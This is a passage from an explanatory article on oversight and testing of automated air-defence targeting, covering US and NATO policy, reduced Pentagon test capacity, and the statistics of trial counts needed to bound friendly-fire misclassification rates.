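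Hawley quotes a provision of US law from the 1980s that let federal agencies support certain systems for destroying ballistic missiles early in flight only if those systems could not open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The quoted text doesn't specify whether a person has to approve each shot or could authorise a system in advance for a given period, and the two readings would have very different effects on a 90-second engagement.

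Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, worries more about generals who trust their dashboards too much than about killer drones, according to the summary of his view in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Requiring a general's approval would not help much if the general relied on the same wrong label as the battery.

### Policy and testing in 2025 and 2026

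Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael whether the Pentagon's governance framework was keeping pace with the growth of its autonomous weapons. He replied that it "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that US forces are already using AI in the war with Iran and said that humans still have a role, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

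Allied policy has the same gap as Directive 3000.09. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but someone has to notice the behaviour first.

The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a staff cut of about half at the office that oversees operational tests. Even before then, testing often came too late. Hawley wrote in 2017 that most serious evaluation took place just before major programme reviews, when development was nearly complete and little time or money remained for a redesign.

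Real incidents may also become harder to count. After the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term covers any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units, so it could include shots that miss. Analysts will have to match records that use the new term with older ones to see whether such incidents are becoming more common.

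### What a test has to measure

The most important measure of a hold-fire rule is the share of friendly objects that the system labels hostile, with confidence above the firing threshold, in conditions unlike its training data. Testers should choose conditions the developers have not used, such as a steep descent with a dead transponder and interference from another radar.

Hawley says his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error automation will cause than how many there will be or when they will happen. Experts can therefore suggest what to test, but they need trials to find out how often the errors occur.

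Suppose that testers run $n$ independent trials with friendly objects and see no confident errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
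|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 228,000 | 1 in 76,000 |

The last row is the rate the classifier in the earlier base-rate example would need for 95% of its flags to be correct. A single error raises the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials.

Repeated looks at the same flight are not independent trials. If testers record 100 flights and take 300 radar looks at each, they have 30,000 looks but may have little more than 100 independent trials, which supports an upper limit of only about 3% on the misclassification rate.

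Each important condition also needs its own trials. If 1% of 30,000 test flights have dead transponders, only 300 trials test that condition. The limit would be 1 in 10,000 overall but 1 in 100 for aircraft with dead transponders. Testers should include more of the rare cases and report those results separately.

Live flights can't supply all these trials, since the coalition flew only about 41,000 sorties in the whole 2003 campaign. Testers could delete the IFF replies from recorded flights and replay the recordings through the software, then use a smaller number of live flights to check that the replays are realistic. If developers use the failures to improve the software, they need new cases to retest it, because the old ones are no longer unfamiliar.

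Testing the safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Showing that a battery would engage fewer than 1 friendly aircraft in a million takes about 3 million trials without an error. Testers could instead use 30,000 trials to show that confident errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, then feed 300 false missile labels into realistic exercises. If the safeguards stopped every shot, that would indicate a failure rate below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in a million after 30,300 trials, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.

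This calculation does not assume that the classifier and the safeguards fail independently, because the second test measures how often the safeguards fail after a wrong label. But the false labels have to come with the dead transponders, broken links and misleading tracks that would accompany them in combat, and crews should not know in advance which labels are false. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a similar practice that the US Army began after the 1991 Gulf War, putting occasional stray friendly vehicles into exercises so that soldiers could practise holding fire.

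Exercises also have to include hostile targets, since a battery that never fires would pass every test with friendly aircraft. If a battery with all its safeguards active stopped 300 out of 300 simulated missiles, testers could conclude, again with 95% confidence, that its miss rate in those conditions is below 1%.
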